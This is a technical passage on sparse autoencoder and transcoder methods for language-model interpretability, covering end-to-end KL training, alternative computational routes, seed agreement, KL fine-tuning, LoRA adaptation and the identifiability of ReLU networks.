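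The gain from an output loss depends on how many features may be active. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs with 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B, using the KL divergence together with the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer. With 160 active features per token, an SAE trained on reconstruction alone did as well or slightly better. He speculates that reconstruction is the simpler objective and is good enough when many features may be active. The result fits the reasoning that an output loss helps most when a dictionary has to leave things out. Because training with the KL divergence takes more compute, Karvonen recommends using it only for a short final stage.

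Later work has used the method as a baseline. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes two SAEs trained only on the KL divergence. In both, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations on a middle stretch of the text. The first SAE is trained on the model's predictions within that stretch, and the second only on its predictions for the text that follows. Dropping information that affects the next token within the middle stretch therefore raises the first SAE's loss, but it raises the second's only if that information also affects the later text.

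### Reaching the right output by another route

Braun and colleagues recognised that, under this objective, the dictionary's reconstruction could produce the right predictions by a different path through the later layers. For instance, a feature could exploit a transformation that the network normally doesn't use or uses for something else. Freezing the later layers does not prevent this, because they will still process activations that never occur with real text.

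A small example makes the risk concrete. Let the activation be $(a,b)$ and let the rest of the network compute

$$a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-10).$$

Suppose $b$ is always 0 on real data, so the second term is zero and the output is $a$. The activations $(3,0)$ and $(0,13)$ both give 3, but $(0,13)$ does so through a term that the network never uses. An output loss is the same for both, although the squared reconstruction error between them is $3^2+13^2=178$.

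A whole dictionary can use this route. Suppose the real activations are $(x,0)$ for various positive $x$. The natural dictionary has one feature with decoder direction $(1,0)$ and activation $x$. A second dictionary has a decoder bias of $(0,10)$ and one feature with direction $(0,1)$, also with activation $x$. It reconstructs $(0,10+x)$, and the network's output is $x$. Both dictionaries have an L0 of 1 and the same total activation, so their end-to-end losses are equal.

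The L1 penalty is lower for a third dictionary, which keeps the bias at $(0,10)$ and uses the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. An activation of $x/\sqrt2$ is enough, because the reconstruction is then $(x/2,\,10+x/2)$ and each term contributes half of the output. The total activation is 29% lower than in the natural dictionary. The end-to-end loss is therefore lower for a dictionary that sends half the signal through an unused part of the network than for the one that describes the network correctly.

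Training may not find these solutions. While $b$ stays below 10, the ReLU is flat, so there is no gradient to push $b$ upwards. If the initial bias puts $b$ above 10, training can use the second term from the start. Two runs with different starting weights could therefore learn different features but produce the same outputs.

The dictionaries differ in the two separate terms, after the ReLU but before the sum. For $x=3$, the original network has the terms $(3,0)$. The second dictionary gives $(0,3)$, a squared error of 18, and the third gives $(1.5,1.5)$, a squared error of 4.5. Only the natural dictionary has no error here.

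### Evidence from GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues tested whether real end-to-end SAEs behave like this by replacing activations with the SAE's output and measuring how far the activations at each later layer moved from their original values. The end-to-end SAE caused much larger errors than the local SAE at every later layer, although both raised the cross-entropy loss by the same amount. They argue that the activations therefore follow a different path, and that the network may be reaching its predictions by different computations.

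Part of this gap is only a matter of scale. Activations at the first token of a text have a length of around 3,000, and the end-to-end SAE at layer 6 reproduced only 11% of that length on average. If the average error includes the first token, this position alone adds roughly 7,000 to the average squared error per token in a text of 1,024 tokens. The typical distance between two activations at this layer is about 82, or about 6,700 when squared, so the first token could add about as much error as replacing every activation with an unrelated one.

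Braun and colleagues therefore also compared the activations after centring them and scaling them to the same length, as layer normalisation does. The end-to-end SAEs then did far better, but were still worse overall. So their later activations differ from the original ones in direction as well as length.

A difference in direction still doesn't prove that the network is computing its output differently. The SAE may have correctly dropped components that the later layers ignore, and such a component, if missing at layer 6, will usually be missing at layer 7 too. The errors don't distinguish this harmless omission from the example, where the sum uses a normally inactive part of the network.

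Comparing dictionaries trained from different random seeds tests more directly whether the decomposition is unique. Braun and colleagues matched each direction in one dictionary with the most similar direction in a second, trained the same way from another seed. Two local SAEs had similar features, but two end-to-end SAEs had quite different ones, even though their L0 and loss increase barely changed with the seed. Braun and colleagues concluded that many different sets of end-to-end features achieve the same output distribution.

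The seed in this experiment determined both the starting weights and the training texts, which makes it a harder test than studies in which every run sees the same data in the same order. But a nearest neighbour is easier to find than a one-to-one match, because several features can share a neighbour.

The local SAEs agreed closely only by comparison with the end-to-end SAEs, as the seed studies described earlier indicate. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features matched between seeds fell from 91.8% for SAEs with 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, though the largest SAEs also had twice as many features active per input. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to the encoder and decoder, which can learn different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features became more common in the deeper layers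 of GPT-2, so a result at layer 6 may not hold at other layers. Braun and colleagues also trained their local SAEs with an L1 penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found to give more overlap between seeds than TopK. The difference between local and end-to-end SAEs in the GPT-2 experiment still stands, because both used the same architecture, penalty and data.

The seed comparison covers only the decoder directions, so it may overstate how different the end-to-end dictionaries are. Suppose each direction combines a part that affects the later layers with an inert part of the same length. If the inert parts are unrelated, two runs could learn features with identical effects and activations, but the cosine similarity between their directions would be only 0.5. An L1 penalty discourages inert parts, since a unit-length direction that has one needs a larger activation to produce the same effect. It's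 unclear how much of the inert parts would remain despite the penalty. Comparing the two runs' feature activations on the same text would help settle whether the seed comparison overstates the difference.

Two other findings fit this explanation. The first is that features are less tightly clustered in the end-to-end dictionary than in the local one. Braun and colleagues measured each feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbor in the same dictionary, and the average was 0.166 higher for the local SAE (95% confidence interval 0.163 to 0.168). They regard tight clusters as a sign of feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several similar directions, so they think the end-to-end dictionary splits features less. Unrelated inert parts would also push the directions of an end-to-end SAE apart, so the difference may not come from reduced splitting alone.

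The second finding comes from an independent test of the same GPT-2 SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, picked features that were alive but inactive in a given text, added their directions to the activations at various lengths, and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. They expected the end-to-end features to have the largest effects, because their training selects for effect on the output. Among SAEs with an L0 near 30, the end-to-end features had the smallest effects. With the inert part described above, a step of length 1 would move the activation only 0.71 in directions that affect the output, which would weaken the effect. Lee and Heimersheim offer a related hypothesis, that the end-to-end features point more evenly in all directions and that GPT-2 responds less to random directions than to directions typical of its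 real activations.

Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that this test has limits. SAEs with the same L0 may not be comparable, because the end-to-end SAE explains more of the network's performance with the same number of active features. They also looked mostly at averages. And adding a feature in a text where it would never activate is different from measuring its role in texts where it does. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training on the output makes each direction more influential.

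Lee and Heimersheim also scaled the SAEs' reconstruction errors to different lengths while keeping their direction. The local SAE's errors had about the same effect as differences between random activations with realistic statistics. The end-to-end SAEs' errors had little effect up to a length of about 50, beyond which the KL divergence rose steeply. Training on the output had evidently produced errors in directions that hardly affect the later layers until the errors exceed a certain length.

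### Adding reconstruction at later layers

Braun and colleagues addressed the alternative routes by comparing intermediate states as well as outputs. For an SAE at layer $l$ of a network with $L$ layers, the loss becomes

$$L=\mathrm{KL}(\hat y\,\|\,y)+\phi\sum_i f_i(a)+\frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\big\|\hat a^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $a^{(k)}$ is the original activation at layer $k$, and $\hat a^{(k)}$ is the activation there when the SAE's output is substituted at layer $l$. The coefficient $\beta_l$ sets the weight of the new term, which is split equally among the later layers. The sum starts at $l+1$, so the loss still does not include the SAE's reconstruction error at its own layer. This is meant to let the SAE discard whatever the later layers don't use, while penalising outputs that change those layers' activations.

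In the small example, the new term corresponds to the comparison after the ReLU. If its weight is large, it outweighs the L1 saving from the mixed direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Some incentive to mix remains, because a slight tilt towards the unused term reduces the L1 penalty in proportion to the tilt, while the new error grows only with its square. A larger weight makes the best tilt smaller. The new term also doesn't penalize harmless errors. If the sum is $(3,7)$ instead of $(3,0)$, the reconstruction error is 49, but the ReLU still gives zero and neither the intermediate terms nor the output change.

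On GPT-2 small, the additional term had the intended effects. The errors at later layers became nearly the same as those of the local SAE, and dictionaries trained from different seeds again had similar features. The SAE trained with this term was still much sparser than the local one, with an L0 of 36.8 instead of 69.4 at layer 6, and it increased the loss slightly less.

Braun and colleagues judge the two end-to-end losses equally good in the number of features they activate, which is approximately right. At layer 6, the SAE with the added term had an L0 of 36.8 and a loss increase of 0.124, while an end-to-end SAE without it had an L0 of 39.7 and a loss increase of 0.099. At layer 10, the SAE with the added term was slightly worse on both measures. At layer 2, it was slightly better on both in a comparison at an L0 of about 18. Matching the later layers made the results only slightly worse,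 and not at every layer.

The added term also made the end-to-end features much more similar to the local SAE's. Without it, the average end-to-end feature had low similarity to its closest local feature, and one group of features was very dissimilar. With the term, the distribution of similarities had two peaks, and Braun and colleagues interpret the lower one as a set of directions very different from those the local SAE found. The end-to-end features also became more clustered within their dictionary, and the local SAE's average nearest-neighbour similarity was now only 0.04 higher (95% confidence interval 0.037 to 0.043).

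To examine these differences, they plotted the features of both dictionaries on a two-dimensional map and looked at regions where one dictionary had many more features than the other. In one region at layer 6, the SAE with the added term had 20 features for "by" and "from", each active in a broad range of contexts. The local SAE had 31, many of them for narrow contexts such as "led by", "stop by" or "step-by-step". In a region of features that predict words for opening a new sentence, such as "However" and "Moreover", the local SAE had 67 features and the other had 3. In a region dominated by the marker between documents, the SAE with the added term had 48 features and the local SAE had 2. So training for the network's behaviour removed some distinctions that the local SAE made and introduced others. They chose the regions by eye, so the counts don't measure how much the dictionaries split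 features overall.

### Comparing the added term with ordinary reconstruction

The added term may have worked simply by bringing the reconstruction objective back. In a transformer this is plausible, because the residual stream carries the SAE's error forward. If $r=\hat a-a$ is the error at the SAE's layer, the error at a later layer is

$$\hat a^{(k)}-a^{(k)}=r+\Delta_k,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the change in everything that the layers in between have added to the stream. If those layers did not respond to the error at all, $\Delta_k$ would be zero and the term would be exactly the local reconstruction loss. A component that the network ignores would then cost as much as it does for a local SAE. In the example with the ReLU, a later layer drops $b$ and the error in it disappears. In a residual stream, $b$ would remain in the sum unless some layer wrote something to cancel it.

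For small errors, the added term weights the error by how much each later layer responds:

$$\sum_k\|\hat a^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\|^2\approx r^\top\Big(\sum_k J_k^\top J_k\Big)r,$$

where $J_k$ is the Jacobian of the activation at layer $k$ with respect to the activation at the SAE's layer. Because of the residual stream, $J_k$ is the identity matrix plus the effect of the layers in between. The added term is therefore a reconstruction loss that charges extra for errors that the later layers amplify and less for errors that they cancel. Braun and colleagues concede that it may encourage the SAE to learn features of less functional importance.

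The SAE trained with the term reconstructed the activation at its own layer worse than a local SAE, which it should have roughly matched if the term did nothing else. On tokens after the first, its output averaged 0.56 times the length of the original activation at layer 6 and 0.32 times at layer 10. The end-to-end SAE without the term had lower ratios, while the local SAE's exceeded 0.9. Both end-to-end SAEs also reproduced the direction of the activation significantly worse than the local one, and at layer 10 the SAE with the term did worse than the one without it.

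These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the effect of the training objective, since the local SAE had about twice as many active features. But sparsity doesn't explain why the SAE with the added term had larger errors than the local SAE at layer 6 and nearly the same errors in later layers. The local SAE's smaller error must have grown by a larger factor, as should happen if the other SAE's loss weights errors by their later effects.

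The direction before layer 10 that hardly affects the predictions is another counterexample, because the SAE with the added term mostly ignored it after the first token. The two peaks in similarity to local features are also evidence against a return to ordinary reconstruction, which should have brought back local features throughout.

At the first token, however, the added term restored ordinary reconstruction at two of the three layers. The SAE's output had 0.99 times the original norm at layers 6 and 10, compared with 0.11 and 0.08 without the term. At layer 2, the ratio was only 0.14. Squared error gives enormous weight to a vector with a norm of 3,000, so some of the improvement in later-layer errors may come from this one position.

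The agreement between seeds does not help decide between the two explanations. Braun and colleagues found that local SAEs also agreed between seeds, so a term that only brought reconstruction back would have produced the same agreement. The missing comparison is an SAE trained on the KL divergence plus the reconstruction error at its own layer, tested with several seeds. They mention that adding reconstruction at that layer might perform better, but did not explore it. They also did not iterate heavily on the design of the loss. Its weight $\beta_l$ was 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 and 0.05 at layer 10, so the strength of the constraint differed greatly between the layers they compare.

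Karvonen has combined own-layer reconstruction with the KL divergence, but for a different purpose. He took a trained SAE on Gemma-2-2B and continued training it with either the KL divergence alone or both terms. The loss on held-out text was nearly the same, but the reconstruction error was significantly worse with the KL divergence alone. In this case, the reconstruction term could prevent that deterioration without visibly worsening the predictions.

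In the GPT-2 experiments, matching the intermediate states gave dictionaries that agreed between seeds, while matching only the outputs did not. This didn't require an accurate reconstruction of the activation at the SAE's own layer. It remains untested how much of the agreement comes from following the network's computation and how much from the residual stream copying the SAE's error into later layers. The term for matching intermediate states is also still a downstream loss, so it can't distinguish between two dictionaries that produce the same reconstructions.

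## Short KL fine-tuning after ordinary training

Training a dictionary on the model's output from start to finish takes a lot of compute, but a short final stage can provide most of the improvement. Karvonen trained SAEs on reconstruction error as usual and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the increase in cross-entropy loss that the SAE causes by 20 to 50%. Much of this gain requires little change to the SAE, which suggests that a downstream loss may mostly adjust a decomposition that ordinary training has already produced.

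### The recipe

The first stage is ordinary training on reconstruction error, with a sparsity penalty if the SAE needs one. Let $R$ be the average squared reconstruction error of a batch, and let KL be the average divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. The final stage minimises

$$L=\tfrac12\big(R+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big),\qquad \alpha=\frac{R}{\mathrm{KL}+10^{-8}},$$

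plus the same sparsity penalty as before. The weight $\alpha$ is recalculated for every batch, which makes the two terms equal in size and keeps their average equal to $R$. A sparsity penalty that suited the first stage should therefore still suit the second. With a fixed weight, the balance would need tuning for each SAE, because the ratio between the two losses ranged from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalised.

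The optimiser has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$ would simply equal $R$, and the KL divergence would have no influence on training. With $\alpha$ constant, the gradient is

$$\nabla L=\frac R2\left(\frac{\nabla R}{R}+\frac{\nabla \mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}}\right),$$

so a 1% reduction in the KL divergence is worth as much as a 1% reduction in the reconstruction error, however small either has become.

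The learning rate starts at $5\times10^{-5}$ and falls linearly to zero. Karvonen found this decay important, although his appendix lists a constant rate for the runs he compared with end-to-end training. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, the L0 drifted during fine-tuning, so he raised or lowered the penalty by 0.1% at each step to keep the L0 at its target. Without this adjustment, an SAE could improve the model's predictions simply by activating more features.

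### Why full end-to-end training costs more

In ordinary training, researchers run the language model only up to the SAE's layer and store the activations. They can then shuffle activations from many texts together and train several SAEs on the same store. A loss on the model's predictions rules out all of these savings:

- The two forward passes and one backward pass at each step cost four times as much as a single forward pass, by Karvonen's count.
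- The model can't stop at the SAE's layer, which doubles the cost for an SAE in the middle of the network.
- Each SAE produces different activations in the later layers, so several SAEs can't share the same passes.

For six SAEs at a middle layer, he multiplies these factors to get up to 48 times as much language-model computation. Total training time grows by less because it also includes the SAEs' own computation.

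Tokens also can't be shuffled across texts, because the model needs whole texts to make its predictions. Each batch therefore contains many correlated neighbouring tokens. But he found that batches of 2 and 32 texts during fine-tuning gave only slightly different results on interpretability benchmarks. The final stage lasts only 0.5 to 10% of a typical training run of 250 million to 5 billion tokens, so these drawbacks apply only briefly.

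### Results on two models

Karvonen trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, using the combined loss either throughout (end to end) or only for the last 25 million (fine-tuning). On Pythia-160M, with 16,000 features and 80 active per token, the fine-tuned SAE did slightly better than the end-to-end one. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 features, the fine-tuned SAE matched or beat the end-to-end one at $k=40$, 80 and 160, and took about half as long to train.

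The fine-tuned SAE did worse at $k=20$. It had not converged, so more tokens or a different learning rate might have removed the difference. But an output loss should matter most for such a sparse dictionary, and a short final stage may be too late to change which features the dictionary keeps.

The comparison probably understates how well the recipe would do in practice. Every run used the same data in the same order, so the first stage did not benefit from shuffling.

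Papers use the name "end-to-end" for different losses. Karvonen describes the method of Braun and colleagues as training on the KL divergence plus reconstruction error, and his own end-to-end runs measure that error at the SAE's layer. Neither of Braun and colleagues' losses includes this term, since their second loss measures reconstruction error only at later layers. Chen and colleagues describe the method as replacing the reconstruction error with the KL divergence, which matches the first loss. The results on Pythia and Gemma therefore show that fine-tuning can replace full training on Karvonen's loss. They don't show that it can replace full training on either of Braun and colleagues' losses, which let the SAE discard whatever the later layers ignore.

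### Adapting the language model to a fixed SAE

Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach and adapted the language model to an SAE that was already trained. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to each frozen weight matrix,

$$W\;\to\;W+AB,$$

where $A$ has only $r$ columns and $B$ only $r$ rows. The correction has rank at most $r$, far below the size of $W$. They froze the SAE and the original weights, and trained $A$ and $B$ to minimise the KL divergence between the original model and the adapted model with the SAE in place.

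On SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection, 15 million tokens of this training closed 30 to 55% of the cross-entropy gap. These SAEs don't fix the number of active features, so adapters went only into the layers after the SAE, where they couldn't change its L0. A TopK SAE does fix that number, so adapters could go into every layer. On Gemma-2-2B, the adapted model matched the end-to-end SAE's final loss in 12 hours, a twentieth of the time the end-to-end SAE took. On Llama-3.2-1B, the adapted model was also faster, but the end-to-end SAE reached a final loss 0.03 lower.

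When the adapters come after the SAE, training them doesn't change the decomposition. The same features are active at the same strengths, with the same decoder directions. The cross-entropy gap still shrank by at least 30%, so it depends on how the later layers respond to the dictionary's errors as well as on the dictionary. Two SAEs with different gaps could therefore have equally good features.

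The correction also seems fairly simple. Adapting only the layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers. Braun and colleagues had identified a risk that training on the output would lead a model to reach its predictions through different computations in the later layers. This did not happen with the adapters, which brought later activations slightly closer to those of the original model over 500,000 tokens. However, the loss increased on 37% of tokens.

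The approach helps when several SAEs are used at once and their errors compound. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, adapters reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. The drawback is that the features now belong to a modified network. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unacceptable in some applications, and Braun and colleagues had frozen the later layers to avoid it.

### A small correction that several methods share

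Karvonen compared fine-tuning with several smaller changes, using a TopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 features and $k=80$.

| What training changes | Improvement compared with fine-tuning the whole SAE |
|---|---|
| A low-rank linear map applied to the SAE's output | About 60% |
| A small neural network added to the SAE's output | About 60% |
| A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's weights | More than half |
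| Low-rank adapters on every layer of the language model | Slightly less |
| Low-rank adapters on the later layers only | Much less |

When he trained the linear map or the small network on top of an SAE that he had already fine-tuned, there was almost no further improvement. He concludes that SAEs trained on reconstruction share an easily correctable source of error, which each method removes.

For the linear map, this result was nearly inevitable. A linear map $I+UV$ applied to the SAE's output gives

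$$(I+UV)\Big(\sum_i f_i\,d_i+b_d\Big)=\sum_i f_i\,(I+UV)d_i+(I+UV)b_d ,$$

which is the output of another SAE with the same activations and different decoder directions. Fine-tuning the decoder could already have found that SAE. The small network is a better test, because it computes something that a decoder can't. Even there, the gains might overlap only because both methods come close to the best predictions that 80 features per token allow, whichever errors they correct along the way.

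The formula also shows how little the decomposition has to change. With the linear map, about 60% of the improvement came without altering which features were active or how strongly. The rank-2 adapter can change the activations, but it moves every encoder direction within one shared plane, and likewise every decoder direction if it also covers the decoder. The 65,000 features therefore can't rearrange independently. Their directions can still move far within the plane, so the low rank doesn't prove that the features barely moved.

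It's less clear what the shared error is. An obvious guess is that reconstruction training neglects directions to which the predictions are sensitive, and that the linear map repairs them. The approximation derived earlier, $\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12 r^\top Gr$ with $G=J^\top FJ$, rules out the simplest version of this guess. If the activations are fixed and decoder directions can have any length, the decoder with the lowest reconstruction error satisfies

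$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat a-a)f^\top\big]=0 .$$

If $G$ were the same at every token, a decoder would minimize the KL divergence whenever $G\,\mathbb{E}[(\hat a-a)f^\top]=0$, and the first decoder already satisfies this condition. A linear map of the output can therefore improve the predictions only if $G$ differs between tokens, the errors are too large for the approximation to hold, or ordinary training stopped short of its optimum.

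The first of these is easy to illustrate. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on two equally common kinds of token, and the correct contribution along its direction is 1 on the first kind and 2 on the second. Reconstruction training settles on 1.5. If errors on the second kind cost nine times as much in the predictions, an output loss settles on

$$\frac{1\cdot1+9\cdot2}{10}=1.9 .$$

The feature is active on the same tokens as before and points in the same direction. Only the size of its contribution has changed.

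If fine-tuning mostly makes adjustments of this kind, two SAEs that learned different features from different seeds should still have different features after fine-tuning. This is a prediction, since neither Karvonen nor Chen and colleagues compared the features of fine-tuned SAEs across seeds.

### How far the features move

Karvonen measured how much fine-tuning changed the weights by computing the cosine similarity between each feature's encoder and decoder directions before and after. The decoder directions changed more than the encoder directions in the TopK SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features and in the ReLU SAE with 65,000, but the encoder directions changed more in the ReLU SAE with 16,000. He plots the similarities without giving values in the text and draws no conclusion about whether the features kept their meaning.

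A larger change in the decoder than in the encoder fits the idea of an adjustment, since the encoder determines when a feature is active. But similar encoder weights do not guarantee similar activations. In a TopK SAE, many features may score close to the cutoff, so slightly rotating their encoder directions can change which are among the $k$ largest. The overlap between the features active on the same text before and after fine-tuning would measure this directly, but he did not report it.

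Indirect evidence suggests that an SAE's starting point matters more than its final loss. SAEs trained on the combined loss throughout had similar cross-entropy scores to the fine-tuned ones but quite different scores on interpretability benchmarks. Karvonen suggests that the two kinds of SAE may have found fundamentally different features that achieve a similar KL divergence. If so, an SAE's training history determined which set of features it learned.

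### Reconstruction error and KL divergence across dictionary sizes

Ordinary training can leave only a small correction for KL fine-tuning because reducing the reconstruction error usually reduces the KL divergence too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 small and on models of the GPT-4 family. When L0 was fixed and only the number of features varied, the KL divergence and the cross-entropy loss increase each followed a clean power law in the reconstruction error. The quadratic approximation gives a reason to expect this, because if a larger dictionary shrinks every error vector by the same factor $c$, the reconstruction error and the KL divergence both fall by a factor of $c^2$.

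The relation between reconstruction error and downstream loss holds only among SAEs of the same kind. It could break when Gao and colleagues changed $k$ after training. At a fixed L0 of 128 on GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs also had a lower downstream loss than SAEs with other activation functions at the same reconstruction error. Reconstruction error can therefore rank dictionaries of different sizes by their effect on predictions, but it is less reliable for comparing architectures or training methods. KL fine-tuning also breaks the relation, because it lowers the KL divergence with little change in reconstruction.

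A small percentage gap in recovered loss can still mean much worse predictions. When Gao and colleagues inserted their SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss increase caused by setting the activations to zero. Yet the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computation. Closing up to half of such a gap would substantially improve the predictions, even if the features stayed the same.

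The cross-entropy gap can even be negative, which makes it harder to interpret the share of the gap that a method closes. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that replacing the original activations with their SAE's output lowered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's loss by 0.20. Their method chooses where to insert the SAE separately for each token, using the gradient of the log-probability of the true next token, so the choice of layer may leak some information about that token. The KL divergence from the original predictions is never negative, and it is positive whenever the predictions differ from the original model's, even if they are better.

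### Use in released dictionaries

At least one large public collection has used the method. For Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe fine-tuning "a select few" dictionaries after ordinary training. They use the loss

$$\frac{R+\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta},$$

with the same rule for $\alpha$. The added parameter $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the KL divergence, and $\beta=1$ gives Karvonen's loss.

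McDougall and colleagues do not list the fine-tuned dictionaries or report what the fine-tuning achieved. Their announcement, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, describes the training without mentioning this step. The model card for one of the ten models, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, sorts the dictionaries by type and position in the network and has no category for fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning was thus an optional step in this collection, and most of the dictionaries were trained on reconstruction alone.

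The collection could still be used for the missing seed comparison. For some types of dictionary, McDougall and colleagues also trained versions from different random seeds at one combination of size and L0. Fine-tuning each version on the KL divergence, and matching features across seeds before and after, would test whether the output loss makes the dictionaries more similar.

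## Transcoders: learning a layer's input–output map

An SAE trained or fine-tuned on the model's output still computes its features from the vector it replaces. A transcoder instead receives one layer's input and predicts that layer's output, again as a sum of a few active features. Training therefore constrains how each feature responds to the input as well as what it adds to the output. According to mathematical results on ReLU networks, a transcoder's features would be almost completely determined if it were exact, as small as possible and correct on every input. Trained transcoders meet none of these conditions. In a recent test against known neurons, they recovered the true directions better than SAEs did, but far from exactly.

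### Architecture and loss

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step and a feedforward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (its neurons) and multiplies by a second matrix. Others had already proposed imitating an MLP with a wider, sparser one, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to explore the idea in detail. For an MLP with input $x$ and output $m(x)$, their transcoder computes

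$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad T(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i+b_d,$$

and training minimises

$$\|m(x)-T(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output $m(x)$ from the MLP's input $x$. An SAE on the MLP's output is trained to reconstruct $m(x)$ from $m(x)$ itself.

Suppose a layer computes $|x|$ from a single number $x$ by adding the outputs of two neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. An SAE trained on the layer's output can reconstruct it exactly with one feature whose activation is $|x|$. It can't learn from the outputs that the layer handles positive and negative inputs separately, because 3 and −3 give the same output. A transcoder has to compute the output from $x$, so it needs two features, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. These features have the same decoder direction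 and differ only in their encoders.

### Connections fixed by the weights

Dunefsky and colleagues mainly wanted to trace how features in one layer cause features in a later layer to activate. Let feature $i$ belong to one transcoder and feature $j$ to the transcoder of a later layer. Feature $i$ adds $f_i(x)\,d_i$ to the residual stream, and feature $j$ takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder direction $e_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token is therefore

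$$f_i(x)\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

The activation $f_i(x)$ varies with the text, but the dot product $d_i\cdot e_j$ depends only on the weights.

SAEs placed before and after an MLP do not allow this separation. The signal between them passes through the MLP's neurons, so the effect of one feature on the other depends on which neurons are active. In Dunefsky and colleagues' example, an experiment on one text shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate it or whether the Polish feature always does.

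Connections through attention split similarly. The head's fixed weights turn $e_j$ into a new direction, which can be compared with earlier decoder directions, while the attention score varies with the text. The method takes that score as given, so it doesn't explain why the head attended to a particular token. The formula also omits layer normalisation, whose scaling factor differs between tokens.

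The same dot product, taken with each token's embedding vector, shows which tokens directly activate a feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames, such as "owsky" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues tested how well such information explains a feature by studying randomly chosen features without looking at any text that activated them. From one feature's connections, they guessed that it responds to semicolons in parenthetical citations, and the text that activated it most strongly confirmed this.

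They also studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. In the MLP most involved, a handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, while many more neurons were needed to do the same. However, the full transcoder performed worse than the original MLP, and performance dropped sharply when they included the 24th feature in their ranking.

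All these connections are properties of the transcoder. They describe the MLP only if the transcoder computes its output in the same way.

### The first comparison with SAEs

In 2024 it was unclear whether a transcoder's features would be less interpretable than an SAE's. Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random features from a transcoder on Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE on the same MLP's input, shuffled them and judged each without knowing its origin. They rated 41 of the transcoder's features interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 uninterpretable, compared with 38, 8 and 4 for the SAE. A difference of three interpretable features in samples of this size could easily be due to chance.

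For the second comparison, they trained SAEs on the MLP's output and transcoders on its input and output, with various sparsity penalties, on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. At a given L0, transcoders raised the cross-entropy loss no more than the SAEs did, and their advantage seemed to grow on the larger models.

The comparison has flaws that could favor either method. Dunefsky and colleagues chose the learning rate for the transcoders and also used it for the SAEs, so better-tuned SAEs might have done as well. But the transcoders had a harder task, because a transcoder must compute the MLP's output from its input, while an SAE only reconstructs the output after the original MLP has run. Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that transcoders performed no worse than SAEs, and left a comparison of the features themselves to later work.

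### When a function determines its network

A transcoder's loss depends on its features only through their sum, like the losses on the model's output. The sum now has to be right across a range of inputs, however, and each activation must be a ReLU of a linear function of the input. Whether different features can still add up to the same function is a question about ReLU networks with one hidden layer,

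$$N(x)=c+\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(k_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

As with a dictionary, reordering or rescaling the neurons doesn't change $N$. Rescaling neuron $j$ here means multiplying $k_j$ and $b_j$ by a positive number and dividing $v_j$ by the same number.

Each neuron switches on or off at the boundary where $k_j\cdot x+b_j=0$, and the function bends there. Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks*, proved for networks with a single output that the function determines all the boundaries at which it bends and the size of each bend. It doesn't directly determine on which side of a boundary the neuron is active, because

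$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u)=\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)+u .$$

Flipping a neuron to the other side preserves the bend and leaves behind a linear term, $v_j(k_j\cdot x+b_j)$. The constant part can go into $c$. The rest must cancel against the terms from other flipped neurons, so flipping a group $S$ preserves the function only if

$$\sum_{j\in S}v_j k_j=0 .$$

If every neuron has its own boundary and no group satisfies this equation, the network is minimal, because a function with $n$ boundaries needs at least $n$ neurons. It is also the only network of its size that computes the function, up to reordering and rescaling.

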